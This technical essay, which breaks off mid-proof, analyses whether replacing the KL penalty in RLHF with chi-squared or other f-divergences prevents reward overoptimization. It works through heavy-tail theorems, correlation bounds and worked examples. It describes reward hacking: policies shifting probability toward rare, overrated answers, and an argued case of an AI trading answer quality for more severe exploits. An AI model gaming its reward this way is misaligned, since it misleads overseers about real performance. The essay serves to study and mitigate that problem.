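# Does replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence prevent reward overoptimization, or only move the point where it begins?

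## The penalty, the proposed replacement and the objection

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it for qualities, such as helpfulness or tact, that nobody can write down as a formula. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic procedure. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then ask people which of two answers they prefer and use these preferences to train a reward model, a second network that scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

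The reward model is only an estimate, and long training against it tends to produce bad answers that score well. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the language model's starting point, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Some researchers propose replacing it with another f-divergence, chiefly the chi-squared divergence, because KL does too little to prevent rare answers with enormous scoring errors. The objection is that every penalty of this kind fails to prevent overoptimization once it is weak enough, so the replacement changes little except the point where overoptimization begins.

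### Training against a learned reward

A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. The reference policy, π₀, is the model before reward training, and π is the policy being trained. The density ratio of a response, t = π/π₀, is how many times more likely the response is under π than under π₀.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the reward into parts: U = V + X. Here U is the proxy reward, the score that training maximizes. V is the true reward, what the designers want, which training never observes. X is the reward error, the difference between them. In this notation training looks for the policy that achieves

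maximum of E_π[U] − β · D(π ‖ π₀),

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π, D is the chosen divergence and β is the penalty coefficient. A large β keeps the model near its starting point. A small β means stronger optimization.

The KL penalty takes little computation. The training program samples a response and computes its log-probability under the current model and under the reference model. It then multiplies the difference by β and subtracts the result from the reward. The average difference over many samples approximates the KL divergence. Most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use this penalty, according to Lambert.

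Overoptimization is a fall in true reward while proxy reward keeps rising. True reward typically improves at first, peaks and then declines. Unlike a model that overfits by memorizing its training examples, an overoptimized model does get better at earning the score, but the score is an imperfect measure of true reward. Lambert lists symptoms including verbose, confident answers that are no more helpful than plain ones, flattery of the user, and rare words repeated because a quirk of the reward model favours them. He also reproduces an experiment from 2022 in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained the language model on one reward model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the held-out one.

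Experimenters can't measure V directly, so they often substitute a larger and more robust reward model, called a gold reward model. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) did this in the RLHF experiments in *Correlated Proxies*.

### The divergences and the policies they produce

An f-divergence takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it, over the reference policy, at the density ratio:

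D_f(π ‖ π₀) = E_π₀[f(t)].

Setting f(t) = t log t gives KL, and setting f(t) = (t − 1)² gives chi-squared. Both divergences are zero when the policies are the same.

Both divergences can be written as averages over the responses that the trained policy produces, with KL as the average of log t and chi-squared as the average of t − 1. A response that has become a thousand times more likely contributes 6.9 to the KL average each time it appears, and 999 to the chi-squared average. At a ratio of a million, the contributions are 13.8 and 999,999. Laidlaw and colleagues base much of their informal case on this comparison, in which the KL penalty grows linearly with log t and the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially.

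Each penalty has its own optimal policy. At the optimum, no transfer of a little probability from one response to another can improve the objective, so U − β f′(t) must have the same value, λ, for every response that keeps some probability. Solving for t gives the general formula of Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*: the density ratio is the inverse of f′, evaluated at (U − λ)/β, with λ set separately for each prompt so that the probabilities sum to one. For KL this becomes

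t ∝ exp(U/β),

and for a penalty of (β/2) times chi-squared it becomes

t = max(0, 1 + (U − λ)/β).

The factor of one half makes the penalties comparable, since KL is close to half of chi-squared when the policies barely differ. Without the maximum with zero, the straight line would give low-scoring responses negative probabilities. Wu and colleagues restrict their formula to functions f for which this cannot happen, which excludes plain chi-squared. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) covers the excluded case by giving such responses probability zero. If no response scores low enough for this to apply, λ is the reference policy's average score.

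The density ratio grows exponentially with the reward under KL and linearly under chi-squared. In both cases it depends only on the reward divided by β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

Suppose, as an artificial example, that the reference policy gives a poor answer (true reward 0) to some prompt half the time and a good answer (true reward 1) half the time. Once in a million times, it gives a faulty answer whose true reward is also 0. The reward model scores the poor and good answers correctly but gives the faulty one 20. The reference policy's average true reward is 0.5, and the two formulas give the following averages after training.

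| β | True reward with penalty β · KL | True reward with penalty (β/2) · chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.00003 | 0.000 | 0.367 |
| 0.00001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At β = 1, the KL optimum puts more than 99 per cent of its probability on the faulty answer, while the chi-squared optimum puts about 0.002 per cent there. The last rows of the table show that the chi-squared optimum also concentrates on the faulty answer when the coefficient is tens of thousands of times smaller.

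### Heavy tails, literal and effective

Much of the theory in this dispute concerns how often extreme errors occur under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(ax) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive a. Power laws, such as those that describe wealth, are heavy-tailed, but the normal distribution is not. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the work by Kwa and colleagues, gives examples of how reward errors could become heavy-tailed. An agent may exploit a flaw in a physics simulator and collect values thousands of times greater than normal, or a response may manipulate a rater who uses an unbounded scale into giving a huge score.

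The property matters because a policy can reach any average score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues prove.

Strictly speaking, the error distribution of a language model with a maximum response length cannot be heavy-tailed. The vocabulary is finite, so the number of possible responses is finite, and the probability of an error larger than the largest among them is zero. Kwa and colleagues address this in a footnote by calling an error distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the values it can take. Only this looser definition applies to real systems, and it has to be judged over the range of errors that optimization can reach.

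Finiteness helps both sides of the argument. It removes the infinities that the proofs against KL rely on. It also means that, as β goes to zero, both formulas above end up putting all the probability on the responses with the highest proxy reward, whatever their true reward.

### What "moving the threshold" can mean

The objection is that using another divergence only moves the threshold for overoptimization. This can mean a change in any of three quantities, and evidence about one does not settle the others.

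The overoptimization threshold is the coefficient β below which true reward starts to fall. In the example, it is just under 2 for KL and about 0.5 for chi-squared. If the replacement changed only this threshold, it would have little value, because a developer could get the same result by keeping KL and choosing a larger β. A wide margin for error in choosing β would still help a developer who cannot observe V.

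Another is the highest true reward that a developer can reach at any coefficient. In the example, this is 0.61 for KL and more than 0.9999 for chi-squared. No choice of β gives a better result with KL, because a penalty weak enough for the policy to strongly favour good answers over poor ones also lets the faulty answer dominate.

The remaining quantity is the tail limit, the heaviest error tail for which a given penalty still bounds the damage. An example with a single faulty answer cannot illustrate this limit, because it is a property of a whole class of error distributions. According to the proofs, chi-squared tolerates much heavier tails than KL.

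The objection holds in full only if the overoptimization threshold changes while the best reachable true reward and the tail limit both stay the same. The small example refutes it as a universal claim. But the example uses a deliberately convenient error, in which the reward model vastly overrates an output that is extremely rare under the reference policy. Whether the objection holds for most practical purposes depends on how much real reward models err in this way.

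### The case for replacing KL

Reward models learn from a limited set of responses, and their scores are least reliable on responses unlike those. According to Wu and colleagues, the usual failure under KL begins when sparse data forces the reward model to extrapolate. The policy then moves into the region of extrapolation, where its score rises while its real performance drops. If the dangerous responses are the ones the reference policy almost never produces, a sensible penalty should rise steeply for them, but the KL penalty grows only logarithmically as the reference policy's probability of producing them falls.

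There is a mathematical version of the same thought. A lemma in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), applied to the reward error, gives

|E_π[X]| ≤ √(1 + χ²(π ‖ π₀)) · √(E_π₀[X²]).

A cap on chi-squared therefore caps the average error, provided the mean square of the error under the reference policy is finite. The inequality does not require X to be independent of V or light-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves similar guarantees for the Rényi divergences, a family whose member of order 2 equals log(1 + χ²).

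Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty on the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits. They use this distribution because small changes in each action can lead an agent to very unusual states over many steps. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, this is equivalent to penalizing the distribution of responses. Thomas Kwa has since endorsed their result as showing that chi-squared works where KL does not. But he added that a policy under such a penalty cannot become exponentially more likely than the reference policy to reach any state, so the method will probably help only where the reference policy is already capable.

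### The case that the threshold merely moves

Developers train on a reward to change the model, and an f-divergence measures only the size of that change. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training in which an automatic checker replaces the learned reward model, notes that the KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. The same is true of the chi-squared penalty. In both formulas, the density ratio of a response to a given prompt depends only on the response's score. Training therefore multiplies the probabilities of two responses with equal scores by the same factor, even if one deserves its score and the other exploits a flaw in the reward model.

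*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) contains an identity that sharpens this. The optimal policy under any f-divergence in its class is also the optimal policy under KL, for a suitably transformed reward. For the chi-squared penalty used here the transformed reward is, up to a constant,

β log(1 + (U − λ)/β)

wherever the density ratio is positive. Choosing chi-squared is thus equivalent to keeping KL and compressing the reward scale. The compression leaves the order of those responses as it was, so it adds no information about which of them are good. A defender of chi-squared can accept all of this and answer that compression is the benefit, because it takes most of the force out of an outlier.

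The guarantees also assume a fixed divergence, which developers are under pressure to loosen in practice. One simple procedure discards every response whose proxy reward falls below a cut-off and otherwise samples from the reference policy. At any given cut-off the density ratio is bounded, which is a stricter condition than a finite chi-squared divergence. Kwa and colleagues nevertheless prove that, if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than it, the average true reward falls back to the reference level as the cut-off rises. A bounded density ratio therefore gives no lasting protection to a developer who keeps raising the target for the proxy reward.

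Overoptimization also need not come from extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues measured light tails in the reward models they tested, although earlier work had found overoptimization in similar models. They attribute the discrepancy to dependence between X and V, meaning that responses that fool the reward model may tend to be bad. There is no particular reason to expect a penalty designed for rare outliers to work against such errors. It would be better to correct the scores, or at least limit them, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* lists a bounded reward as a remedy alongside a change of penalty.

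## Proofs about which error tails each divergence can withstand

A penalty withstands an error tail if every policy with a limited divergence from the reference policy also has a limited average error. This depends on how fast the divergence grows as the policy makes rare, highly scored responses more common. Proofs show that chi-squared withstands much heavier tails than KL, although it also fails if the tail is heavy enough.

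### KL and heavy-tailed rewards

To prove that KL fails, Kwa and colleagues construct the bad distributions directly. They start with the distribution of proxy rewards under the reference policy, choose a high cut-off x, and raise the total probability of rewards above x to c/x, for some fixed number c. All rewards above x become more likely by the same factor, and all rewards below it become slightly less likely. The rewards above x now contribute more than c to the average, because each is larger than x and their total probability is c/x. The average therefore rises by at least about c, provided it was finite to begin with.

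The KL divergence of this change is at most about (c/x) · log(1/P(U > x)). If the tail is heavy, P(U > x) eventually exceeds e^(−ax) for every positive a, so the logarithm is less than ax and the divergence is less than about ac. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence goes to zero as the cut-off rises. Because c was arbitrary, a distribution arbitrarily close to the reference in KL can have an arbitrarily high average, which is Theorem 1.

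A power law shows the sizes involved. Suppose P(U > x) = x⁻³ for all x above 1, with c = 1 and x = 1,000. The reference policy exceeds the cut-off with probability q = 10⁻⁹, and the new distribution exceeds it with probability p = 10⁻³. The density ratio takes only two values, so both divergences have simple formulas:

KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

chi-squared = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)).

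The table gives the results for this tail and for the heavier tail x^(−1.5), again with c = 1.

| Tail P(U > x) | Cut-off x | Rise in average reward | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁻³ | 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| x⁻³ | 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |
| x^(−1.5) | 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.0025 | 0.030 |
| x^(−1.5) | 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 0.000006 | 0.001 |

If the cut-off rises while the gain stays fixed, the KL divergence goes to zero under both power laws. The chi-squared divergence grows under the lighter one and goes to zero under the heavier one. For a tail x^(−a), the chi-squared divergence of the construction is roughly c² · x^(a − 2), which grows if a is above 2 and vanishes if a is below 2.

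Theorem 2 is the converse. If the reward is light-tailed, a limit on KL does limit the average, and the average returns to the reference level as KL goes to zero. A standard inequality gives the size of the limit. For every positive s,

E_π[X] ≤ (KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E_π₀[e^(sX)]) / s.

The right-hand side is finite if e^(sX) has a finite average for some s, as it does when the tail is light. If the error is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the best choice of s gives an upper bound of σ√(2 · KL) on the average error. At a KL of 8, a policy's average error is therefore at most four standard deviations.

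Theorem 3 extends the failure from distributions of rewards to language models. A language model generates a response one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each complete response by a factor that depends only on its reward. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and original distributions of responses equals the KL divergence between the corresponding distributions of rewards. The next-token probabilities of the new distribution then define a policy. The result also covers KL penalties on the occupancy measure, so switching to such a penalty does not prevent the failure.

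If the true reward is light-tailed and reward errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can go to infinity along this sequence of policies. But by Theorem 2, applied to V, the true reward ends no higher than it started. This does not require the error to be independent of the true reward.

When the tail is heavy in the strict sense, the training objective E_π[U] − β · KL has no maximum at any positive β, because the average of exp(U/β) under the reference policy is infinite. The formula t ∝ exp(U/β) fails for the same reason. No KL coefficient is therefore safe, however large a developer makes it.

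However, the theorems show only that bad policies with excellent scores exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence both grow without limit, which could let the true reward grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL at a fixed value. Their informal argument imagines an AI that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits a flaw and how severely. Under a fixed KL limit, it can raise its score with more severe exploits if it offsets the added divergence by exploiting less often or lowering quality. Once the score is high, lowering quality reduces it much less than exploiting less often does, so the AI will probably lower quality.

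A version of the argument also applies to finite models. Suppose training makes a response with reference probability q appear a fraction α of the time, where α is small but much larger than q. According to Kwa and colleagues, KL rises by about α log(α/q). The average proxy reward rises by α times the response's excess score, so the change improves the KL-penalized objective if the excess exceeds β log(α/q). For a particular text with a reference probability of e^(−1000), produced one time in a hundred, the excess must be more than about 995β. Chi-squared rises by about α²/q, which here has 431 digits. An error tail is thus effectively heavy for KL when scores grow faster than the negative logarithm of the reference probability. This condition is hard to meet for long, specific strings but much easier for a flaw that many different responses share.

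### A rule for the tail each penalty tolerates

The power-law calculation generalizes. Consider a penalty that grows like the k-th power of the density ratio, for some k above 1. The average error under the trained policy equals the reference average of t · X, and Hölder's inequality separates the two factors:

E_π[|X|] ≤ (E_π₀[t^k])^(1/k) · (E_π₀[|X|^m])^(1/m), where m = k/(k − 1).

The penalty controls the first factor. The second depends on the reference policy and the reward model, and it is finite if the error has a finite moment of order m = k/(k − 1). For chi-squared, k = 2 and m = 2, so the error needs a finite variance.

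A Pareto tail of index a, P(X > x) = x^(−a), has finite moments of every order below a, so the penalty must have k above a/(a − 1). This threshold rises from 1.5 at a = 3 to 3 at a = 1.5 and to 11 at a = 1.1. No penalty helps when a is 1 or less, because the average error is already infinite under the reference policy.

The rule is exact for power laws. In the construction of Kwa and colleagues, the reference average of t^k above the cut-off is about c^k · x^(a(k − 1) − k). This goes to zero when a is below k/(k − 1), so a policy can again obtain a fixed gain with a vanishing penalty. When a equals k/(k − 1), the two-block construction is not quite enough, but a more gradual increase in the probabilities has the same effect. Chi-squared, for which k = 2, therefore also fails when the index is exactly 2.

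KL corresponds to the limit k = 1, where the required moment has infinite order. KL fails for every power law and for the lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed even though all its moments are finite. Any k above 1 is sufficient for lognormal errors, so chi-squared is stronger than they require.

Several well-known f-divergences can't withstand error tails as heavy as KL can. Forward KL swaps the arguments to give KL(π₀ ‖ π), and has f(t) = −log t. Total variation has f(t) = |t − 1|/2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of both policies from their midpoint. For all three, f(t)/t stays bounded as the density ratio t grows, so making a response a million times more likely adds about as much to the divergence per unit of probability as making it a thousand times more likely.

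The penalty then fails if rewards are unbounded, even if their tail is light. Suppose rewards follow a normal distribution, and training moves 0.001 of the probability onto rewards more than 100 standard deviations above the mean. The average reward rises by about 0.1 standard deviations. KL is about 5, whereas forward KL and total variation are about 0.001 and Jensen–Shannon is about 0.00035. At 1,000 standard deviations, the gain is ten times larger and KL is about 500, but the other divergences barely change. The formula for the optimal policy shows the same problem. Under forward KL, the optimal density ratio is β/(λ − U), so λ would have to be greater than every possible reward, which is impossible if rewards have no upper limit.

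| Penalty | Growth of f(t) for large t | Condition on the error | Power laws x^(−a) it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, Jensen–Shannon, total variation | no faster than t | an upper limit | none |
| KL | t log t | light tail | none |
| k-th power | t^k | finite moment of order k/(k − 1) | a above k/(k − 1) |
| Chi-squared | t² | finite variance | a above 2 |
| Hard cap on the density ratio | infinite above the cap | finite average | a above 1 |

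### The same mathematics in risk management

Insurers and financial analysts studied this problem before it arose in language-model training. They start with a reference model of losses that they suspect is slightly wrong, then compute the worst expected loss over all models within a given divergence of it. Finding this worst case, by shifting probability towards large losses, is the same optimization problem that a policy solves when it exploits reward errors.

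Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, compared KL with the k-th power divergences. They found that any KL ball around a power-law, lognormal or heavy-tailed Weibull model, however small its radius, contains models with an infinite average loss. A power-divergence ball around a power law contains somewhat heavier power laws. The heaviest members of such a ball around a lognormal are lognormals with a slightly larger variance parameter. They considered this too restrictive because they wanted the ball to include fat-tailed models that might be true, so they designed a family of divergences between KL and the powers. An RLHF developer wants the ball to exclude heavy-tailed distributions, because each one is a policy that training might choose.

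They also proved that balls of different sizes contain the same kinds of tail. If a distribution with a heavier tail than the reference lies at any finite divergence from it, another distribution with essentially the same tail lies within any smaller radius. To construct one, mix a tiny share of the distant distribution into the reference. The mixture keeps the heavy tail, and its divergence from the reference shrinks with the share. The result holds for both KL and the power divergences. It answers part of the objection that a new divergence only moves the threshold, because excluding a type of tail requires changing the divergence, and tightening a limit on KL never does it.

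Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) study how much heavier a tail can become in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*. They define the worst-case tail separately at each level x, as the greatest probability of exceeding x under any distribution in the ball. For a k-th power divergence and a reference tail x^(−a), the two-block calculation gives a worst-case index of a(k − 1)/k. Chi-squared therefore halves the index, and an index above 2 stays above 1, which matches the condition for a finite average. For a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability moves along the loss scale, they find a worst-case index that does not depend on the reference. An f-divergence ignores the sizes of the losses, so its protection against large losses depends entirely on how rare they are under the reference.

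This dependence complicates repeated training. For large rewards, the chi-squared optimum has a density ratio proportional to the reward, so a proxy reward with tail index a under the reference policy has index a − 1 under the trained policy. For example, one round of training would reduce an index of 3 to 2. If the developer then used the trained model as the reference for another round, the variance would be infinite and the chi-squared guarantee would no longer apply.

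### From limited error to a gain in true reward

A limit on the average error does not guarantee that the true reward improves. If the proxy reward rises by one point and the limit on the error is two points, the true reward may have fallen. To guarantee improvement, Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r across the reference policy's behaviour. They chose this assumption because designers usually pick a proxy that tracks their goal in ordinary situations. Under this assumption, the proxy can still be very wrong on behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows.

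Let σ_U and σ_V be the standard deviations of the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy. Write G for the proxy gain in standard deviations, (E_π[U] − E_π₀[U])/σ_U, and H for the true gain, (E_π[V] − E_π₀[V])/σ_V. Theorem 5.1 then reads

H ≥ (1/r) · (G − √(1 − r²) · √χ²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the trained policy's occupancy measure from the reference policy's, or simply of its responses in the case of a chatbot.

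The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, then subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy reward. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under that policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (Hölder's inequality with k = 2), its average under any policy is at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². Its average under the trained policy is G − rH, and rearranging gives the theorem.

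Laidlaw and colleagues turn the right-hand side into a training objective, the proxy reward minus λ√χ² with λ = σ_U√(1 − r²). The bound is zero at the reference policy, so a policy that maximizes the bound cannot have a lower true reward than the reference policy. The theorem does not guarantee that a better policy is available. They also show that the bound is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, a factor of about r/2 for weak correlations.

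One of their counterexamples shows that the bound can miss an obvious improvement. It has two prompts, and the policy has a real choice on only one of them, where the proxy and the true reward favour the same answer. Yet the bound is zero or negative for every policy, because part of the proxy reward's variance comes from the difference between the prompts. No policy can change which prompts arrive, but this variance still lowers r and increases σ_U. Reward-model scores may also differ greatly between prompts, so it makes sense to apply the theorem to each prompt separately, using the correlation among responses to that prompt.

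Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a sharper bound. They asked which true reward, among all those with correlation r to the proxy, would be the worst for a given policy, and solved for it exactly. In the same notation their result is

H ≥ r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²).

The formula comes from splitting the policy's change in density ratio, t − 1, into a part proportional to the rescaled proxy reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The proportional part has length G and the total squared length is χ², so the remainder has squared length χ² − G². The true reward splits in the same way, into r times the rescaled proxy reward and a remainder of length √(1 − r²). The proportional parts contribute rG to the true gain. The remainders contribute an unknown amount, at worst minus the product of their lengths. Some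 possible true reward attains this worst case, so no better bound can follow from r, G and χ² alone.

With r = 0.5, G = 1 and χ² = 1, the original bound guarantees a true gain of 0.27 standard deviations, and the sharper one guarantees 0.50. But the two bounds are always positive for the same policies, namely those with

G > √(1 − r²) · √χ².

The refinement increases the improvement that a developer can count on without extending the guarantee to any further policy.

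### The exact result for the chi-squared optimum

The worst-case term in the sharper bound vanishes when t − 1 is proportional to the rescaled proxy reward. The chi-squared optimum has this form as long as it gives no response zero probability, because then t − 1 = (U − E_π₀[U])/β for each prompt. It follows that

H = r · G.

For a single prompt, the true gain equals the correlation r times the proxy gain, with both gains measured in standard deviations. The same holds on average over many prompts if r and the standard deviations describe the variation within prompts. The shape of the error does not matter as long as the overall correlation remains positive. Errors may depend on the true reward and may be concentrated in a few terrible responses. In the original units, the true gain is the covariance of U and V divided by β, so it keeps growing as β falls. Under this penalty, overoptimization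 cannot begin before some response reaches zero probability.

The example of the poor, good and faulty answers fits this guarantee, which has no counterpart for KL. The example's correlation is 0.999, and the true reward starts to fall at a β of about 0.5, where the poor answer's probability reaches zero.

However, the exact result covers only a modest amount of training. It holds only while every response keeps a nonzero probability, which requires β to be larger than the gap between the average score and the lowest score. If the lowest score is four standard deviations below the average, the proxy gain under the exact result is at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Real response sets probably include some very low scores, and training usually aims for larger gains than this.

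Beyond that point the general bounds still apply but weaken gradually. For proxy rewards that are normally distributed under the reference policy, the next table gives the correlation that guarantees an improvement in true reward when the optimum under each penalty reaches the same proxy gain.

| Proxy gain (standard deviations) | Correlation needed, chi-squared optimum | Correlation needed, KL optimum |
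|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 1.25 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| 1.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Chi-squared needs less at every level because its optimum, by construction, has the smallest chi-squared divergence of any policy with the same proxy gain. If a developer knows only the correlation, this policy is the safest way to obtain that gain. But these are worst-case figures, and a policy that fails the test may do no harm. For example, if the proxy and true rewards are jointly normal, the KL optimum also achieves H = r · G at any correlation.

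### What the guarantee assumes

Both rewards must have a finite variance under the reference policy. This holds for any model with a finite set of responses and finite scores, but the variance can still be huge, and a huge error variance lowers the correlation. In the three-answer example, raising the faulty answer's score from 20 to 20,000 reduces r from 0.999 to 0.024. The chi-squared optimum at β = 0.52 still does surprisingly well, reaching a true reward of 0.96 with about 4 per cent of responses faulty. The gain in proxy reward is small when measured in standard deviations because the variance is enormous, but the covariance between the two rewards has hardly changed.

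The correlation must be positive, but in the same example it turns negative once the faulty answer's score exceeds about 500,000, even though that answer appears only once in a million responses. Beyond that score, any chi-squared penalty strong enough to keep every response's probability above zero lowers the true reward. A developer cannot calculate r without observing V, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose its value.

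The trained policy must also produce only outputs that the reference policy could produce. Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation does not constrain the true reward of any other output, so that reward could be arbitrarily bad. Language models normally satisfy this condition in theory, because they give every possible string some positive probability. The condition also limits what the penalty can achieve, since Laidlaw and colleagues note that their bound cannot guarantee an improvement that requires behaviour the reference policy never shows.

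For agents that act over many steps, these results concern the occupancy measure. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can provide a similar bound.

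## What happens when the penalty is weakened or the reward is rescaled

The bounds on reward error hold at a given divergence from the reference policy. When a developer lowers the penalty coefficient β to get more from training, the divergence grows and the bounds loosen. Critics of chi-squared focus on the case where the penalty is too weak to matter. They are right about that case if the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward, because a weak enough chi-squared penalty then leaves no gain in true reward. When the penalty is strong, all smooth f-divergences give nearly the same result. The argument for replacing KL therefore depends on what happens at intermediate values of β.

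### Scaling the reward is the same as scaling the penalty

Suppose a developer multiplies every proxy reward by a positive number c. The training objective becomes

c · E_π[U] − β · D(π ‖ π₀) = c · (E_π[U] − (β/c) · D(π ‖ π₀)).

Multiplying the reward by a constant c > 0 changes the objective from E[r] − βD to cE[r] − βD, which equals c(E[r] − (β/c)D). The factor c in front does not affect which policy scores highest, so the optimal policy is the same as for the original reward with penalty coefficient β/c. This holds for any divergence D, so a chi-squared penalty protects against reward rescaling no better than KL does.

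Adding a constant has no such effect, because Wu and colleagues show that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if their difference depends only on the prompt. The spread of the scores does matter. If a developer divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, prompts with closely bunched scores get a weaker penalty than prompts with widely spread ones.

The spread of reward scores is partly arbitrary, because reward models usually learn from comparisons between pairs of answers. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a numerical true reward exists when people supply only comparisons. A retrained reward model may rank answers much as the old one did but spread the scores twice as widely. A penalty coefficient that was safe for the old model is then half as strong relative to the reward.

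The equivalence between rescaling the reward and changing the penalty applies when the coefficient β is fixed during training. If a developer instead maximizes proxy reward under a limit on the divergence, multiplying the rewards by a positive constant c does not change which policy has the highest proxy reward within that limit. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β during training to hold KL near a target, which has a similar effect. But the developer still has to choose the target, and raising it weakens the penalty just as lowering β does.

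### True reward as an average over scores

For a given prompt, the density ratio t at the optimum depends only on a response's proxy reward. Write m(u) for the average true reward, under the reference policy, of the responses that score u:

m(u) = E_π₀[V | U = u].

The trained policy's true reward is then

E_π[V] = E_π₀[t(U) · m(U)].

The penalty determines the weights t but cannot change m, which depends only on the reference policy and the reward model. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) classify methods for choosing among sampled responses by the weight each method gives to a score. KL gives exponential weights and chi-squared gives linear ones. The Tsallis divergences lie between these, with weights proportional to max(0, 1 + (α − 1)U/β)^(1/(α − 1)), which approach the exponential as α falls to 1 and are linear at α = 2.

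Under any of these penalties, overoptimization can occur only if m falls somewhere as the score rises. At every β, t is an increasing function of (U − λ)/β, which is a straight line in U. Lowering β makes the line steeper, so the old and new lines cross at a single score. Responses above that score become more likely and those below it become less likely, except any whose probability stays at zero. If m never falls, this moves probability to responses whose average true reward is at least as high, so E_π[V] cannot drop.

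When m falls at high scores, the choice of f affects how soon the policy reaches those scores. With a finite set of responses, the policy's average approaches the value of m at the highest score as β goes to zero, whichever f-divergence is used. If that value is below the reference policy's average, a developer who keeps weakening the penalty will eventually get a worse model than the original.

### The limit of a vanishing chi-squared penalty

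Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write the optimum for the penalty (β/2) · chi-squared in a form that makes the limit easy to study:

t = max(0, (U − s)/β).

The cut-off s is the earlier λ minus β, and responses that score less than s get zero probability. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* explains that a penalty can produce such cut-offs if the slope of f at zero is finite, as it is for chi-squared but not for KL. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the average of max(0, U − s) under the reference policy equals β.

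The amount by which a score exceeds s is the length of the interval from s to U. Adding up all the levels r in that interval gives

π = ∫ (P(U > r)/β) · π₀(· | U > r) dr, for r from s to infinity.

Here P is probability under the reference policy, and π₀(· | U > r) is the cut-off policy that keeps only responses scoring above r. The weights P(U > r)/β sum to one, so the chi-squared optimum is a mixture of cut-off policies, all with cut-offs of at least s.

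As β goes to zero, the average of max(0, U − s) also goes to zero, so s rises, without limit if the scores have no maximum. The true reward of the chi-squared optimum is a weighted average of E[V | U > r] over levels r above s. If E[V | U > r] converges to some value as r rises, the optimum's true reward must converge to the same value.

Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues supplies that value for a class of heavy-tailed errors. It has these conditions:

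- X and V are independent, and V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, which means that P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) approaches 2 for two independent errors X₁ and X₂. This is slightly stricter than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p above 1, x^p · P(V > x)/P(X > x) goes to zero.

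Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ r] returns to E[V], the reference policy's average, as r rises. The average true reward of the chi-squared optimum must then also return to E[V] as β goes to zero. If V is normally distributed, for example, lognormal errors and power-law errors with an index above 2 both meet the conditions. Chi-squared passes the moment test for these errors, so the damage is bounded at every fixed coefficient. But the improvement in true reward still disappears in the limit, while the proxy reward grows without bound.

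The proof concerns which values of V are likely once X + V exceeds a high cut-off r. Given V = v, the error X must exceed r − v, so the distribution of V is multiplied by P(X > r − v). Kwa and colleagues divide the possible values of V using a threshold h that grows slowly with r.

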